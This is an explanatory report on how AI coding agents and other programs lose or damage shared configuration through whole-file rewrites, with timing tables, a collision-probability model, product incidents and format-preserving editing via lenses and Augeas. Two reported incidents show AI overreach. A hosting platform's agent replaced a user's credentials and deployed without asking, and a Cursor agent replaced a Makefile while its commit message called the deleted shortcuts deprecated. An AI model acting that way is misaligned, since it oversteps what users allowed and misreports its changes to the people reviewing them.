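# How Autonomous Agents Change Shared Configuration: Whole-File Rewrites and Safer Alternatives

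## What does it mean for an agent to rewrite a shared setting?

Most software takes part of its behaviour from configuration, which consists of files, databases or online services that hold values such as time limits, schedules and access lists. Configuration is shared when more than one person, program or AI agent reads it and may change it. People and scripts have edited shared configuration for decades, and AI agents now do so too. To change one value, an agent often reads the entire configuration, edits its own copy and writes the entire copy back. That last step is a whole-document write, which replaces the whole configuration however small the intended change.

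Take a web service that reads its settings from a small file, `settings.json`:

```json
{"timeout": 30, "allowed_hosts": ["a.example", "b.example"], "debug": false}
```

The service times out after 30 seconds without a reply, connects to only two hosts, and leaves debugging messages out of its logs. An operator asks an agent to raise the timeout to 60 seconds. At about the same time, a deployment script adds a new server, `c.example`, to the list of hosts.

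| Step | What happens | `settings.json` afterwards |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 | The agent reads the file | timeout 30; hosts a, b |
| 2 | The script adds `c.example` | timeout 30; hosts a, b, c |
| 3 | The agent changes 30 to 60 in its own copy | timeout 30; hosts a, b, c |
| 4 | The agent writes its whole copy to the file | timeout 60; hosts a, b |

The timeout is now 60, as the operator wanted, but the new server is missing from the list. This is a lost update, where a change disappears because a later write started from a copy made before the change. Neither the agent nor the script received an error.

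The agent also has to reproduce every line of the file, and a mistake in any line unrelated to its task is a collateral change, meaning an alteration outside the intended edit. Even a small mistake can have serious effects. Until April 2026, one unrecognised event name in the settings file of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, could make the program ignore the whole file, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*. Saving the file is another risk. Many programs save a file by emptying it and filling it again, so a crash or a second writer at the wrong moment can leave an incomplete document that the service cannot parse.

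### Why the agent's copy does not follow the file

In this report, an agent is a language model that acts through tool calls. Some of the text the model produces is a request, in a fixed format, to run a tool, such as one that reads a file. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. The programmer Simon Willison similarly defines an agent as a language model with tools that works towards a goal in a bounded loop.

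*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how several agents can work on the same systems at once, describes a model's context, or input, as append-only. Each step adds text at the end and leaves earlier text unchanged, partly because the system can then reuse computation it has already done on that text. An agent that reads a setting *x* and gets *v*₀ will therefore go on treating *v*₀ as the value of *x* after somebody has changed it to *v*₁. Only a new read, or a message from the surrounding program, brings the context up to date.

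In the example, step 1 puts a list of two hosts into the context. Step 2 changes the file on disk but not the context. By step 3 the agent is working from a stale read, a value it still relies on after the source has changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) formalizes this with a read snapshot *S*, which each agent accumulates and which pairs every file it has read with that file's version at the time. If `settings.json` was at version 1 when the agent read it, then *S* = {(`settings.json`, 1)}. The script's edit moves the file to version 2, but the agent's next write still depends only on *S*.

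An ordinary script that reads a file and writes it back has the same weakness, but usually for only a few milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues put the comparable interval for an agent at seconds to minutes, most of it spent on the model's computation. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems of several agents, argues that these long intervals make stale reads and lost updates more likely. Security researchers call this interval the gap between time of check and time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) treats it as a vulnerability in agents, because an attacker, like an innocent process, can change the environment between two of the agent's actions.

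An agent's context can be wrong even about a file the agent itself wrote. Claude Code lets a person edit a proposed file before accepting it. If the agent isn't told about the edit, its context will still contain the text it proposed instead of the version saved to disk. Anthropic added a notice of such edits to the file-writing tool in April 2026.

### Blind writes, read-modify-writes and idempotence

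A blind write sets a value regardless of the old one. For example, setting the timeout to 60 gives the same result whether it was 30 or 45 before. A read-modify-write reads a value, computes a new one from it and writes the result back. Doubling the timeout requires a read-modify-write, and so does adding a host to a list that can only be written as a whole.

A read-modify-write is atomic when the system that holds the data carries out all the steps as one operation, so no other write can happen between the read and the write. Processors have instructions that do this. Fetch-and-add increases a number in memory, and compare-and-swap stores a new value only if the memory still holds the value the program expected.

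The agent performs a non-atomic read-modify-write on `settings.json`. It reads and writes the file in separate tool calls, with the model's computation in between. The second call is a blind write, which replaces the file's contents regardless of what they are at that moment. The operator had asked for a blind write to one key, which could not have harmed the host list, but the agent made a blind write to all three keys.

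Lyu and colleagues classify writes a little differently, by their effect on the stored data. They count overwriting a configuration key as a blind write and appending to a collection as a read-modify-write. Their test is idempotence. An operation is idempotent if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, or *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Setting the timeout to 60 is idempotent because a repeat leaves it at 60, but appending `c.example` to the list is not, because a repeat leaves the host in the list twice. The two distinctions do not match perfectly. Lyu and colleagues themselves mention that a partial update that merges new values into a document builds on what is already there, yet can be repeated without harm.

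Idempotence matters because an agent cannot always tell whether a write went through. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that a response can time out after the write has taken effect. If the agent then retries, repeating "set the timeout to 60" does no harm, but repeating "append this host" creates a duplicate.

A whole-document write is also idempotent, but that makes a retry safe only if nothing else has changed the document in between. Suppose the agent's write succeeds but the reply gets lost, and the script then adds `c.example`. When the agent sends the same document again, it deletes the new host.

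### Why whole-document writes are so common

Often the interface only supports replacing the whole configuration. On Unix systems, the program cron runs commands on a schedule, and each user can have a table of jobs, the crontab. The manual page *crontab(1)* (Vixie and Dean, 2019) lists options to install a table from a file, print it, remove it or open it in an editor. There is no option to add a single job, and the editor option also ends by installing the complete table. In a transcript in Red Hat's *Why crontab is deleted when running on 'crontab' or 'crontab -' command*, a user whose table has one job runs `crontab`, types a different job and finds that the new line has replaced the old one. The user then runs `crontab -`, types nothing and is left with an empty table. To add a job safely, an agent has to print the table, add its line and install the result, as in the running example.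 The cronie version of the program, which the manual page covers, saves a backup of the previous table when it is edited or deleted.

Access policies in Google Cloud follow the same pattern, with more at stake. A policy records who holds which role in a project. Google Cloud's *Method* page for the call that sets this policy warns that the call replaces the existing policy and "cannot be used to append additional IAM settings" (IAM stands for identity and access management). The caller must supply the complete policy. An optional mask can limit the call to certain fields, but the role assignments all sit in one field, so granting one person one role still means sending everyone's role assignments. Google Cloud cautions that services may stop working altogether if the caller leaves out a service account, which is an identity that a program uses.

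Desktop preferences show the pattern on a small scale. GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, keeps each preference under a key, and some keys hold lists. Red Hat's *GSettings Keys Properties* gives the keyboard options as an example. One option lets a key combination shut down the graphical session, and another turns the right Alt key into a compose key for typing special characters. An administrator who wants both must put them in a single value. Users of the command-line tool must do the same, because Arch Linux's *gsettings* manual describes `set` as setting a key to the value supplied, and *GSETTINGS(1)* lists no command to append. A stale write can erase other entries in that list but cannot touch other keys, so it can do less damage here than in a crontab or an access policy.

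A plain file such as `settings.json`, by contrast, doesn't have to be replaced whole, and the usual coding agents have a tool for partial edits. But replacing the file is the easier call to get right. For Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the *File system tools reference* lists two arguments for `write_file`: a path and the new content. The `replace` tool needs a path, a description of the change, the exact old text and the new text. By default it succeeds only if the old text occurs exactly once, so the model has to quote enough of the surrounding text to identify the right place. If a file has only three settings, the whole file is hardly longer than the edit.

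Claude Code has a similar pair of tools. Its Edit tool swaps one exact string for another, and the match fails if the indentation differs by even one character. Its Write tool takes the full content and "doesn't append or merge", according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Anthropic says the agent uses Edit for partial changes, so a one-line change need not become a whole-file write. Before version 2.1.228, every model had to read an existing file before overwriting it. Newer models may now overwrite a file they haven't read in the session, provided that the read tool is available and reading the file would not require a permission prompt. Partly read files and notebooks still require a read first. The old rule put some version of the other settings into the context, though it did not make the later write atomic.

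### Who else writes, and why permission is not enough

This matters mainly because the agent is rarely the only one changing the configuration. Red Hat's *Configuring GNOME at low level* explains that administrators set defaults on a GNOME system and users can override them, unless the administrator has locked the setting. People on several machines can edit the same crontabs on a network drive. Background programs also save settings, and deployment tools update them with each release.

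Some of the programs that write to shared settings are easy to overlook. CLI Agent Spec's *Global Configuration State Contamination*, part of a set of design guidelines for command-line tools that agents use, describes tools that change a user's global settings as a side effect of normal work. Its examples include an update that silently converts the settings file to a new format, and an agent that sets an output format for its own task and so changes it for every later session, human or automated. Automated build and test jobs that share a file system can inherit each other's settings in this way. The program that runs the agent may also write to shared settings. When a Claude Code user approves a web domain and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the rule to a settings file in the project. If an agent is rewriting that file in the same session, its changes can conflict with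 those of the program running it.

Other agents can also interfere with a change. In a small experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents that wrote to one shared key with no protection silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials. Agents can conflict even when they write to different places. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs software in containers. Agent A had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty software image. Agent B had to set up a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later take a small share of real traffic, using the same image as the original. A listed the services before the canary existed. B read the service's image 4.5 seconds into the run, while it was still the faulty one, and created the canary at 6.1 seconds. A repaired the original at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the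 canary still had the faulty image. It would have had the right one if either agent had finished before the other began.

Both agents had permission to do everything they did. Access control determines who may write, but it does not check whether the writer's information is current. Google Cloud requires a particular permission to replace a project's policy, and a caller with that permission can send back a policy it read an hour ago. The service does reject some harmful changes. For example, it will not remove the last owner who has accepted the terms of service from a project outside any organisation, though a caller can remove every owner from a project inside one.

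Researchers disagree about what should count as a safe write. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* treats a write as valid only if no file the agent has read has changed since. Zheng and colleagues consider such a rule too blunt. In their example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed its checks and may go into use. The snapshot's record then changes, either through a routine audit entry, which leaves the snapshot fit for use, or through a failed check, which makes it unfit. Both changes make the agent's reading out of date, but only the failed check makes it wrong to put the snapshot into use.

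The settings file falls between these cases. After the script has added `c.example`, the operator's reason for a 60-second timeout still stands, and setting that one key would be safe, but writing back the old file would remove `c.example`.

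## How does a rewrite erase another process's change?

The lost update in `settings.json` can happen even when the agent and the deployment script both work correctly, if the timing is unlucky. Suppose the agent takes two minutes between reading the file and writing it, and the deployment script reads, edits and writes it within 50 milliseconds.

| Time | Action | Reply | `settings.json` afterwards |
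| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 10:00:00.00 | Agent reads the file | Full text | timeout 30; hosts a, b |
| 10:01:00.00 | Script reads the file | Full text | timeout 30; hosts a, b |
| 10:01:00.05 | Script writes its copy, with `c.example` added | Success | timeout 30; hosts a, b, c |
| 10:02:00.00 | Agent writes its copy, with the timeout at 60 | Success | timeout 60; hosts a, b |

Both success messages are accurate, because the operating system stored the text each writer sent. Neither request specified the earlier version its text was based on, so the operating system had no reason to reject either one.

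Checking afterwards doesn't help much, because each writer looks only for its own change. If the script reads the file back right after writing it, it finds `c.example` in the list. If the agent reads the file back after 10:02, it finds a timeout of 60. A person reviewing the agent's edit can miss the problem too. If the review tool compares the new text with the copy the agent read, the only difference is the timeout, which has changed from 30 to 60. The missing host shows up only in a comparison with the file as it was just before the agent's write.

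A lost update can also bring back something that another writer deleted. If the script had removed `b.example` because an attacker had taken over that server, the agent's write would have put it back on the list of permitted hosts.

Database theory has a test for this kind of interference, called serializability. Overlapping jobs pass if their result matches the result of running the same jobs one at a time, in some order. If either the agent or the script finishes before the other starts, the file ends up with a timeout of 60 and three hosts. The overlapping run produced a different file, so it fails the test.

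### How likely is a collision?

The risk depends on how often others write and on the length of the conflict window, which is the time between the agent's read and the write that depends on it. Let other writes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and let the window last for a time T. Divide the window into *n* short slices. Each slice contains a write with a probability of about λT/*n*, so the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − λT/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). The chance of at least one write in the window is therefore

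P = 1 − e^(−λT).

With six writes an hour, λ is 1/600 per second, which gives these values:

| Time between read and write | λT | Chance of at least one other write |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| 50 milliseconds (script) | 0.00008 | 0.008% |
| 2 minutes (agent) | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 63% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 99.8% |

Rewriting the whole file therefore causes a collision in about one of every five or six edits by an agent, but almost never when a script does it. Over ten edits, the chance of at least one collision is 86% for the agent and still under 0.1% for the script. Adding agents raises λ. If four agents each rewrite the file six times an hour, each faces 18 writes an hour from the others, and the chance of a collision in a two-minute window rises to 45%.

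The formula assumes that the other writes are independent of one another and of the agent, and that their rate stays constant. Real writes tend to cluster. An operator may ask for a longer timeout during an outage, when colleagues and scripts are changing the same file, so the risk is higher than one calculated from the hourly average. Regular schedules affect the result less. If a timer triggers another write every ten minutes, a two-minute window that starts at a random moment has a 20% chance of containing one.

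The calculation also assumes that every other write changes something and that no lock or check, such as a version token, blocks the agent's write. It counts only the changes that the agent erases, but another slow writer can erase the agent's change in the same way.

Lyu and colleagues argue that most changes to things an agent has read leave its plan intact. But a whole-document write erases every change made to the document between the agent's read and its write, even those that don't affect the plan. The chance of losing a change is therefore the same as the chance that another process changes the document in that interval.

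A delay can cause the same damage even when no AI is involved. In the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, redundant copies of a program were applying plans for DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. One copy, running unusually late, wrote a much older plan over a newer one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the regional endpoint of the company's DynamoDB database service.

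### Are coordination failures really concurrency failures?

*Position*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, generalizes from cases like these. Researchers often blame the failures of multi-agent systems on poor communication or coordination. The paper argues that many of them are concurrency problems of a kind that database researchers have studied for decades, and it describes four hazards:

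- **Stale read.** One agent reads `config.yaml` and writes code for the network endpoints listed there. Meanwhile another agent updates the file for new infrastructure, so the code uses the old endpoints.
- **Lost update.** Two agents rewrite the same source file, one to speed up a function and the other to fix a bug elsewhere, and only the later change survives.
- **Stale correction.** One agent broadcasts a plan and another sends a correction, but a third starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it.
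- **Action-message desynchronization.** In a shared game world such as Minecraft, an agent acts on a message about a state of the world that another agent has already changed.

Only the lost update destroys stored data. In the other cases, the stored data can be correct while an agent acts on an outdated version of it.

Some of the paper's best evidence comes from CAID, a system for coding agents. Agents that worked in separate copies of a repository, with checks when their work was merged, scored 63.3%. Agents that shared one workspace scored 55.5%, below the 57.2% of a single agent. The evidence from CodeR, another coding system, is harder to interpret because its task graph both puts dependent work in order and serves as a plan. When its developers removed the graph, the share of problems resolved fell from 22% to 10%, but losing the plan could account for part of the drop.

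The share of failures that concurrency explains is less certain. *Position* cites one collection of failures in which 36.9% fell under "inter-agent misalignment", and traces these to stale reads and inconsistent state. Lyu and colleagues cite an audit with a similar share, but describe the category as including agents that act on the same resource unaware of each other, which suggests that it covers other problems too. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) analysed the 944 issues that concerned multi-agent behaviour, out of 22,848 closed issues in 21 projects. The most frequent causes were problems with workflow, tool integration and memory. Some of those may be concurrency faults, but the headings don't show how many.

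*Position* answers four objections, one of which is that sufficiently capable models will resolve conflicts by themselves. It replies that conflicts become almost certain as agents multiply, however good the model is, and that nobody can debug or audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights. The settings file example supports this reply, because even a more capable model would have had no sign that its copy was out of date. It could reread the file just before writing, but that would only shorten the conflict window, not eliminate it.

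*Position* argues that database locks and transactions need adapting, though others hold that they already solve the problem. According to the paper, a lock held while a model runs blocks everyone else for minutes, and cancelling the work instead wastes minutes of expensive computation. This objection concerns how long an agent's operations last, and locks and transactions themselves suit a small settings file well.

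Another objection relies on conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which merge simultaneous edits so that all copies eventually agree. *Position* replies that copies can agree on a state that breaks the application's rules. In the running example, a merge would have saved the new host. But suppose debugging must stay off whenever the list contains an outside host. If one writer turns debugging on while another adds an outside host, a merge keeps both changes and breaks the rule.

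Software teams already have branches, automated tests and consistency protocols. *Position* accepts these as a starting point but argues that agents still need interfaces that make isolation, validation and rollback explicit. The argument applies to agents that share changeable state. Agents with separate inputs face less of this risk, and poor reasoning or planning may limit them more.

### Agent programs that overwrite their own settings

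The clearest documented cases come from the programs that run agents. These programs keep settings and internal state in shared files, and their ordinary code writes to those files without a model deciding to do so.

In version 0.0.402 of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, each session reads `config.json` at startup, keeps it in memory and writes the entire file back when the user changes a setting, as lindz0 reported in *Config file race condition when running multiple CLI sessions simultaneously*. If a user trusts a new folder in one session and then allows a web address in another that was already open, the second write erases the folder from the file. The conflict window can be as long as the session has been open. If other processes write to the file six times an hour, a session that started an hour ago almost certainly holds an outdated copy.

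Claude Code had a more visible fault that made the file itself unreadable. The program keeps global state, including cached feature flags, in `~/.claude.json`. One user ran two sessions in different projects on the same Windows machine and reported 16 corruptions in about an hour. The damaged copies ranged from 157 bytes to 18 kilobytes, and the error was "Unexpected EOF", meaning the text ended before the JSON was complete. Each time, Claude Code detected the damage and restored a backup, which erased anything the program had written since that backup. The backup's old feature flags also disabled remote control of the session.

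Anthropic lists a fix in Claude Code version 2.1.59, released on 26 February 2026, for a corruption fault that could erase login details when several instances ran at once. But IsDown's *Claude Code showing "JSON Parse error"* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's status notices, dates a new problem with competing writes on Windows to the same version. Anthropic released a fix in version 2.1.61 about three hours after announcing the problem, then kept monitoring corruption rates because the fault was unpredictable and depended on the user's environment. In March, version 2.1.71 fixed a fault that made plugin installations disappear when several instances ran, a loss closer to the Copilot case.

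The Kilo Code CLI, another coding agent, could damage its settings file even when nobody changed a setting. In *Kilocode CLI Race Condition*, ActaVerba traced the fault in version 0.17.0 to the function that loads the configuration. After every load, it saved the whole file again to store any missing default values, so agents started in parallel made competing writes. After some runs, the file ended with an extra closing brace, and later sessions could not parse it.

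A text editor keeps another copy of the file in its window, which may include changes the user hasn't saved. In Google's Antigravity editor, autosave can run while an agent is still generating a new file, and the editor then saves an empty file. The agent finds that the file already exists and skips the rest of its write, so the generated text is lost.

### What renaming and locking can fix

These cases involve two separate problems, damaged files and lost changes, and the usual remedies do not fix both. Files get damaged because an ordinary save empties the file before refilling it, so a crash during the save can leave the file incomplete, and a process that reads it during the save can get only part of the contents.

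Two overlapping saves can also mix their texts. Suppose that the deployment script and the agent's write tool both empty `settings.json`. The script then writes its longer text, with three hosts, and the tool writes its shorter text, with two, from the beginning of the file. The last 13 characters of the longer text are left over, and the file ends like this:

```text
"debug": false}ebug": false}
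```

The extra brace in the Kilo Code file fits this pattern. If one copy is two characters longer than the other, the leftover text is a line break and a closing brace.

Atomic file replacement prevents this damage. The program writes the complete new text to a temporary file in the same directory, then renames that file to `settings.json`. On Unix systems the rename switches the name from the old file to the new one in a single step, so any program that opens `settings.json` gets either the complete old document or the complete new one. Each writer needs its own temporary file, because writers that share one can mix their texts in it. Atomic replacement doesn't prevent the loss of `c.example`, because the agent's rename at 10:02 would still install a complete and valid document with only two hosts.

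Preventing the lost update requires a lock that covers both the read and the write. A writer acquires the lock, reads the file, makes its change, writes the file and releases the lock. Any other process that requests the lock in the meantime has to wait, and then reads a version that includes the first writer's change.

The code that ActaVerba proposed for Kilo Code locks the configuration file only in the function that saves it. This would stop two saves from mixing, but two sessions could still read the same old version. The first would lock the file, save its change and release the lock. The second would then lock the file and save its outdated copy, erasing the first session's change. ActaVerba also suggested saving the configuration only when someone has changed it, which would remove most of the competing writes.

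| Method | Can a reader find an incomplete file? | Can a change get lost? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Ordinary save | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary file and rename | No | Yes |
| Lock during the write only | Yes, after a crash or if the reader ignores the lock | Yes |
| Lock from read to write | Yes, after a crash or if the reader ignores the lock | Only if some writer ignores the lock |
| Lock from read to write, with rename | No | Only if some writer ignores the lock |

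Most file locks on Unix systems are advisory. The operating system records which process holds the lock but does not stop a program from writing to the file without it. If the agent's tool locks `settings.json` and the deployment script doesn't, the script can still write between the agent's read and its write, and the agent will then erase the new host.

File locking is harder for agents because they read and write in separate tool calls. An operating-system lock normally ends when the program holding it closes the file or exits, so a lock taken by the read command is released before the model starts its edit. To protect the whole edit, the program running the agent would have to hold the lock throughout, which would keep every other writer waiting while the model computes. A single command that takes the lock, rereads the file, changes one key and saves the result holds the lock for only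 a few milliseconds.

Even a program that uses atomic replacement and a lock can lose both protections under load. *RFC*, a proposal to Claude Code's developers by 4RH1T3CT0R7, examined the decompiled code of version 2.1.59, which used both. If the rename failed on Windows, however, the program fell back to an ordinary save, and if it could not get the lock, it wrote without one. A lock is hardest to get when many processes are trying to get it, which is also when writing without it is most likely to erase another process's change. Such competition was common because the code called the save function from 74 places.

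4RH1T3CT0R7 proposed retrying instead of falling back, combining frequent writes into fewer ones, and moving rapidly changing data to a separate file. The proposal's security review warned that retrying could block the program or let one process take over a lock that only appeared abandoned. The project closed the proposal without merging it.

### When the model chooses to replace everything

In other cases the model itself issues a command that replaces a shared value, discarding what was there. Often no other process is writing at the time, so these are not lost updates in the strict sense.

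For example, the Windows PATH setting lists the folders to search for programs in a single text value, so adding a folder means rewriting the whole list. In *Incorrect Modification of Windows User PATH by Cursor*, a user reports losing existing PATH entries while installing development tools for STM32 microcontrollers with Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor's support staff replied that the model had generated a command, most likely `setx PATH` followed by a new value, that overwrote the list instead of adding to it. They advised the user to review such commands before confirming them, but the user answered that they had approved the changes by hand. To notice the problem, the user would have had to know what the list already contained and that `setx` replaces it.

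An agent may also be unable to read the values it replaces. On the hosting platform Railway, environment variables hold a service's settings and passwords. murphycrews reports in *Incident Report* that a user asked Railway's agent for help with a service that kept failing for lack of storage credentials. The user had already attached a storage bucket, with all the credentials in place. The agent could see that the variables existed but not their secret values, which the platform hides from it. It concluded that the bucket was missing, created an empty one, replaced the credentials with references to the new bucket and deployed the service, all without asking. It could not look up the old values, and the service was still failing when the session ended. This is one user's account, without a reply from Railway. If it is accurate, neither a lock nor a second read would have helped, because the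 agent never had the values it needed to restore.

Ordinary software can make a similar mistake when a read fails without an error. Namecheap's *API Documentation* warns that its call for setting a domain's DNS records deletes every record the caller leaves out, so a program must fetch all the existing records before adding one. One program that used this call looked for the existing records under a label that began with `https`, while Namecheap's replies used `http`. It found none and sent only the new record, which deleted the rest. An agent using such a tool could request the right change and still delete the domain's existing records.

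Crontabs have the same weakness. Zhang reported in *"bin/system-cube.sh cron" will overwrite user's crontab* that a script in Apache Kylin, a data-analysis system, deleted all the user's existing scheduled jobs when it installed its own. Kylin's developers fixed the script. An agent that runs a script with this fault will delete the user's jobs too, even if the model can edit a crontab safely.

The name of a command's option may not make clear that it erases existing settings. In Google Cloud, `--set-env-vars` removes any existing variables that aren't listed, and *Configure environment variables for services* calls it "a destructive action". A reader could easily assume from the name that it leaves the other variables alone. An agent that wants to change one variable has to know that it doesn't before running the command.

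Later review doesn't always catch a replacement either. In *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, a Cursor user describes asking an agent for new database migration scripts. The agent replaced the project's whole Makefile, a file of named shortcuts for routine commands, with one that contained only migration commands. This deleted the shortcuts for deploying the software and starting its development server, which people still used. The commit changed about 62 files, and its message described the deleted shortcuts as deprecated.

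## How does a rewrite damage settings that nobody meant to change?

An agent can damage `settings.json` even when no other process touches the file. Software that loads and saves the file may drop or alter some of what it read. If the model writes out the new file itself, it may miscopy a line. A lock or an atomic rename won't prevent these collateral changes, because the errors are already in the text the agent saves.

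Suppose the agent raises the timeout with a short script. The script parses the file (turns its text into values in memory), changes one value and serialises the result (turns the values back into text). Python's standard JSON library happens to use the same layout as `settings.json`, so only the timeout and perhaps a line break at the end change. JavaScript's standard function leaves out the spaces after colons and commas, so its output differs from the original throughout the line, but the service still reads the same values. Rewriting other files this way removes more than spaces.

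### What parsing and saving can lose

In each of these examples, a program loads a file and saves it without anyone asking for a change to the part shown.

| What changes | Before | After | Cause |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Comment | `timeout: 30  # proxy gives up at 50` | `timeout: 30` | The parser discards comments |
| Key order | `{"timeout": 30, "debug": false}` | `{"debug": false, "timeout": 30}` | The writer sorts keys |
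| Duplicate key | `{"debug": true, "debug": false}` | `{"debug": false}` | The parser keeps only the last value |
| Large integer | `{"account": 9007199254740993}` | `{"account": 9007199254740992}` | The parser rounds the number |
| Quoted text in YAML | `country: "no"` | `country: no` | The writer considers the quotes unnecessary |
| Default value | `{"timeout": 30}` | `{"timeout": 30, "retries": 3}` | The program fills in missing settings |
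| Unknown field | `{"timeout": 30, "proxy": "p.example"}` | `{"timeout": 30}` | The program keeps only fields it recognises |
| Secret | `{"password": "x7Qp"}` | `{"password": "********"}` | The read returned a mask |
| End of a long list | 500 hosts | 200 hosts | The read stopped at a size limit |

Losing a comment doesn't affect the running service, but it can lead to a later mistake. The comment in the table is the only warning that a 60-second timeout would exceed that of the proxy in front of the service. Reordering settings usually doesn't affect the service either, but it fills a review with changed lines, making a real change easy to miss. Some programs apply rules in the order they appear, so reordering them can change how the program behaves.

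Duplicate keys are riskier because parsers handle them differently. Suppose a file turns debugging on and then, further down, sets the same key to off. A service whose parser keeps the first value runs with debugging on. Python and JavaScript keep the last value, so when an agent's script in either language loads and saves the file, only the "off" setting remains, and the service stops debugging the next time it reads the file.

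The large integer is 2⁵³ + 1. JavaScript ordinarily stores numbers in a floating-point format with 53 significant binary digits, so it rounds some whole numbers above 2⁵³. Small settings such as timeouts are safe, but account and message identifiers can be long enough to change, and the rounded identifier may belong to somebody else. Python's JSON library keeps whole numbers exact, so the same edit made in Python would not change these identifiers.

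The YAML example arises because an unquoted `no` means false in YAML 1.1 but is ordinary text in YAML 1.2. A writer that follows the newer version can therefore leave out the quotes, and a service that follows the older one then reads false instead of the country code for Norway. Similarly, if a template or a model drops the quotes from the version number `"1.10"`, a YAML parser reads it as the number 1.1.

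A rewrite that saves default values into the file, as the Kilo Code CLI did after every load, doesn't change the service's behaviour at first. But if the next release raises the default number of retries from three to five, this installation stays at three, and nobody can tell from the file whether a person chose that value. Rewrites can also drop settings, often because program versions differ. During a gradual upgrade, an old copy of a program may load a file that already contains a setting for the new version, ignore that setting, and leave it out when saving.

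A rewrite can damage settings when the agent never received their original content. A settings service may show asterisks in place of a password, and if the agent sends the whole document back, the asterisks can become the new password. A tool may also return only the beginning of a long file, which can look complete to the agent. If the agent writes that part back as the whole file, the rest is lost. The agent platform OpenClaw has added safeguards against this loss.

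### What would a faithful round trip look like?

The lens, a concept from programming language research, provides a precise way to describe these faults. Foster and colleagues developed it for the view update problem, in which someone edits a simplified version of some data and a program has to carry the edits back to the original. *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations* (Foster, Greenwald and colleagues, 2007) defines a lens as a pair of functions, `get` and `put`. `get` extracts the simplified version, called the view, from the source. `put` takes the old source and an edited view and produces a new source.

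Their example is an address book that holds a phone number and a web address for each person. The view shows only names and phone numbers. In the view, someone changes Pat's number, deletes Chris and adds Jo. The put function updates Pat's number and keeps Pat's web address from the old address book. Jo has no web address there, so put fills in a default.

For a settings file, let *s* be the text of the file and *v* the values a program reads from it. A well-behaved lens obeys two laws, given here in the notation of *Making View Update Strategies Programmable* (2018):

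put(*s*, get(*s*)) = *s*  (GetPut)

get(put(*s*, *v*)) = *v*  (PutGet)

GetPut requires that a file stay exactly the same when it is loaded and saved without an edit. PutGet requires that reading the new file after an edit return exactly the edited values.

An ordinary parser and serialiser have no proper put function, because the serialiser builds the new text from the values without using the old file, so it can't restore comments that the parser discarded. GetPut therefore fails for any file that isn't already in the serialiser's own layout. Sorted keys, rounded integers, added defaults and dropped fields also break GetPut. The unquoted `no` breaks PutGet too when the service reads the file under YAML 1.1, because the program saved a string and the service gets back false.

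A put function that also takes the old file as input can repair some of this. If the password in the edited view is still a row of asterisks, put can keep the real password from the old file, which satisfies GetPut. The field still violates PutGet, because a read returns asterisks even after the agent sets a new password. The agent therefore cannot confirm the change by reading it back.

A tool can satisfy both laws and still delete every comment in a file when only the timeout changes. For example, it might return the original text if no value has changed and otherwise write a new file without comments. Such a tool satisfies GetPut because an unedited file comes back intact, and PutGet because the edited values are all correct.

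Foster and colleagues discuss an optional law, PutPut, that rules out this tool. It requires two successive puts to have the same effect as the second alone. Together with GetPut, this means that changing the timeout from 30 to 60 and back must restore the original file, including its comments. But PutPut also forbids behaviour that people may want. In the address book, deleting Chris and then adding Chris again gives Chris the default web address, because the old one was deleted with the entry. Foster and colleagues don't require PutPut because several of their most useful building blocks violate it.

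A faithful round trip for configuration therefore needs GetPut, PutGet and a third condition, that the text outside the intended edit stays the same. All three are easy to test on a copy of the file. For GetPut, loading and saving the copy without a change should produce identical text, byte for byte. For PutGet, a test can change one value, save, reload and check that this value is the new one and all the others are the same as before. For the third condition, the old and new text should differ only at the intended place.

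Even a correct lens does not prevent a lost update. Suppose the agent obtained its view *v* before the script added `c.example`. PutGet requires the new file to contain exactly the values in *v*, so a correct put function removes `c.example`.

### How format-preserving editors work

Augeas, an editing library for Linux configuration files, applies these laws to real formats. A program reads each file as a tree of labelled values, changes the tree and calls Augeas to save it. Augeas is also designed to make what *AUGEAS* (Lutterkort, 2008) calls "minimal" edits. For example, changing one host's alias in `/etc/hosts`, the file that matches network addresses to names, should alter only that host's line.

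Before Augeas can edit a file, someone has to describe the file's format as a lens, which is built from small patterns. Some patterns store the text they match in a tree, and others leave out text such as spaces and comments. When Augeas reads the file, it keeps the omitted text as a skeleton with holes where the stored values were. When it saves, it fills the holes from the tree. A new entry has no skeleton, so the lens supplies default text, such as a tab between address and name.

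The lens also has to decide which part of the file a comment belongs to. This file is modelled on one of Lutterkort's examples:

```text
10.0.0.1 gateway
10.0.0.2 printer
# Used by the nightly backup
10.0.0.3 database
10.0.0.4 mail
```

Suppose a program deletes the printer. If the lens restores comments by position, the comment stays after the second host, which is now between `database` and `mail`, so the note about `database` looks like a note about `mail`. Augeas's lens for this file restores comments by key instead, which keeps the comment directly above `database`. The tree holds the right hosts in both cases. Lutterkort (2008) wrote in *augeas*, a message to a mailing list, that keeping comments and formatting caused most of the pain of building Augeas.

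Before Augeas uses a lens on any file, a typechecker tests whether the lens obeys GetPut and PutGet. One check is that, if a lens consists of two patterns in a row, any matching text can be split between them in only one way. Otherwise the same text could produce different trees. Augeas also refuses to produce a tree if the lens matches only part of a file, so an unfamiliar line causes an error instead of disappearing at the next save.

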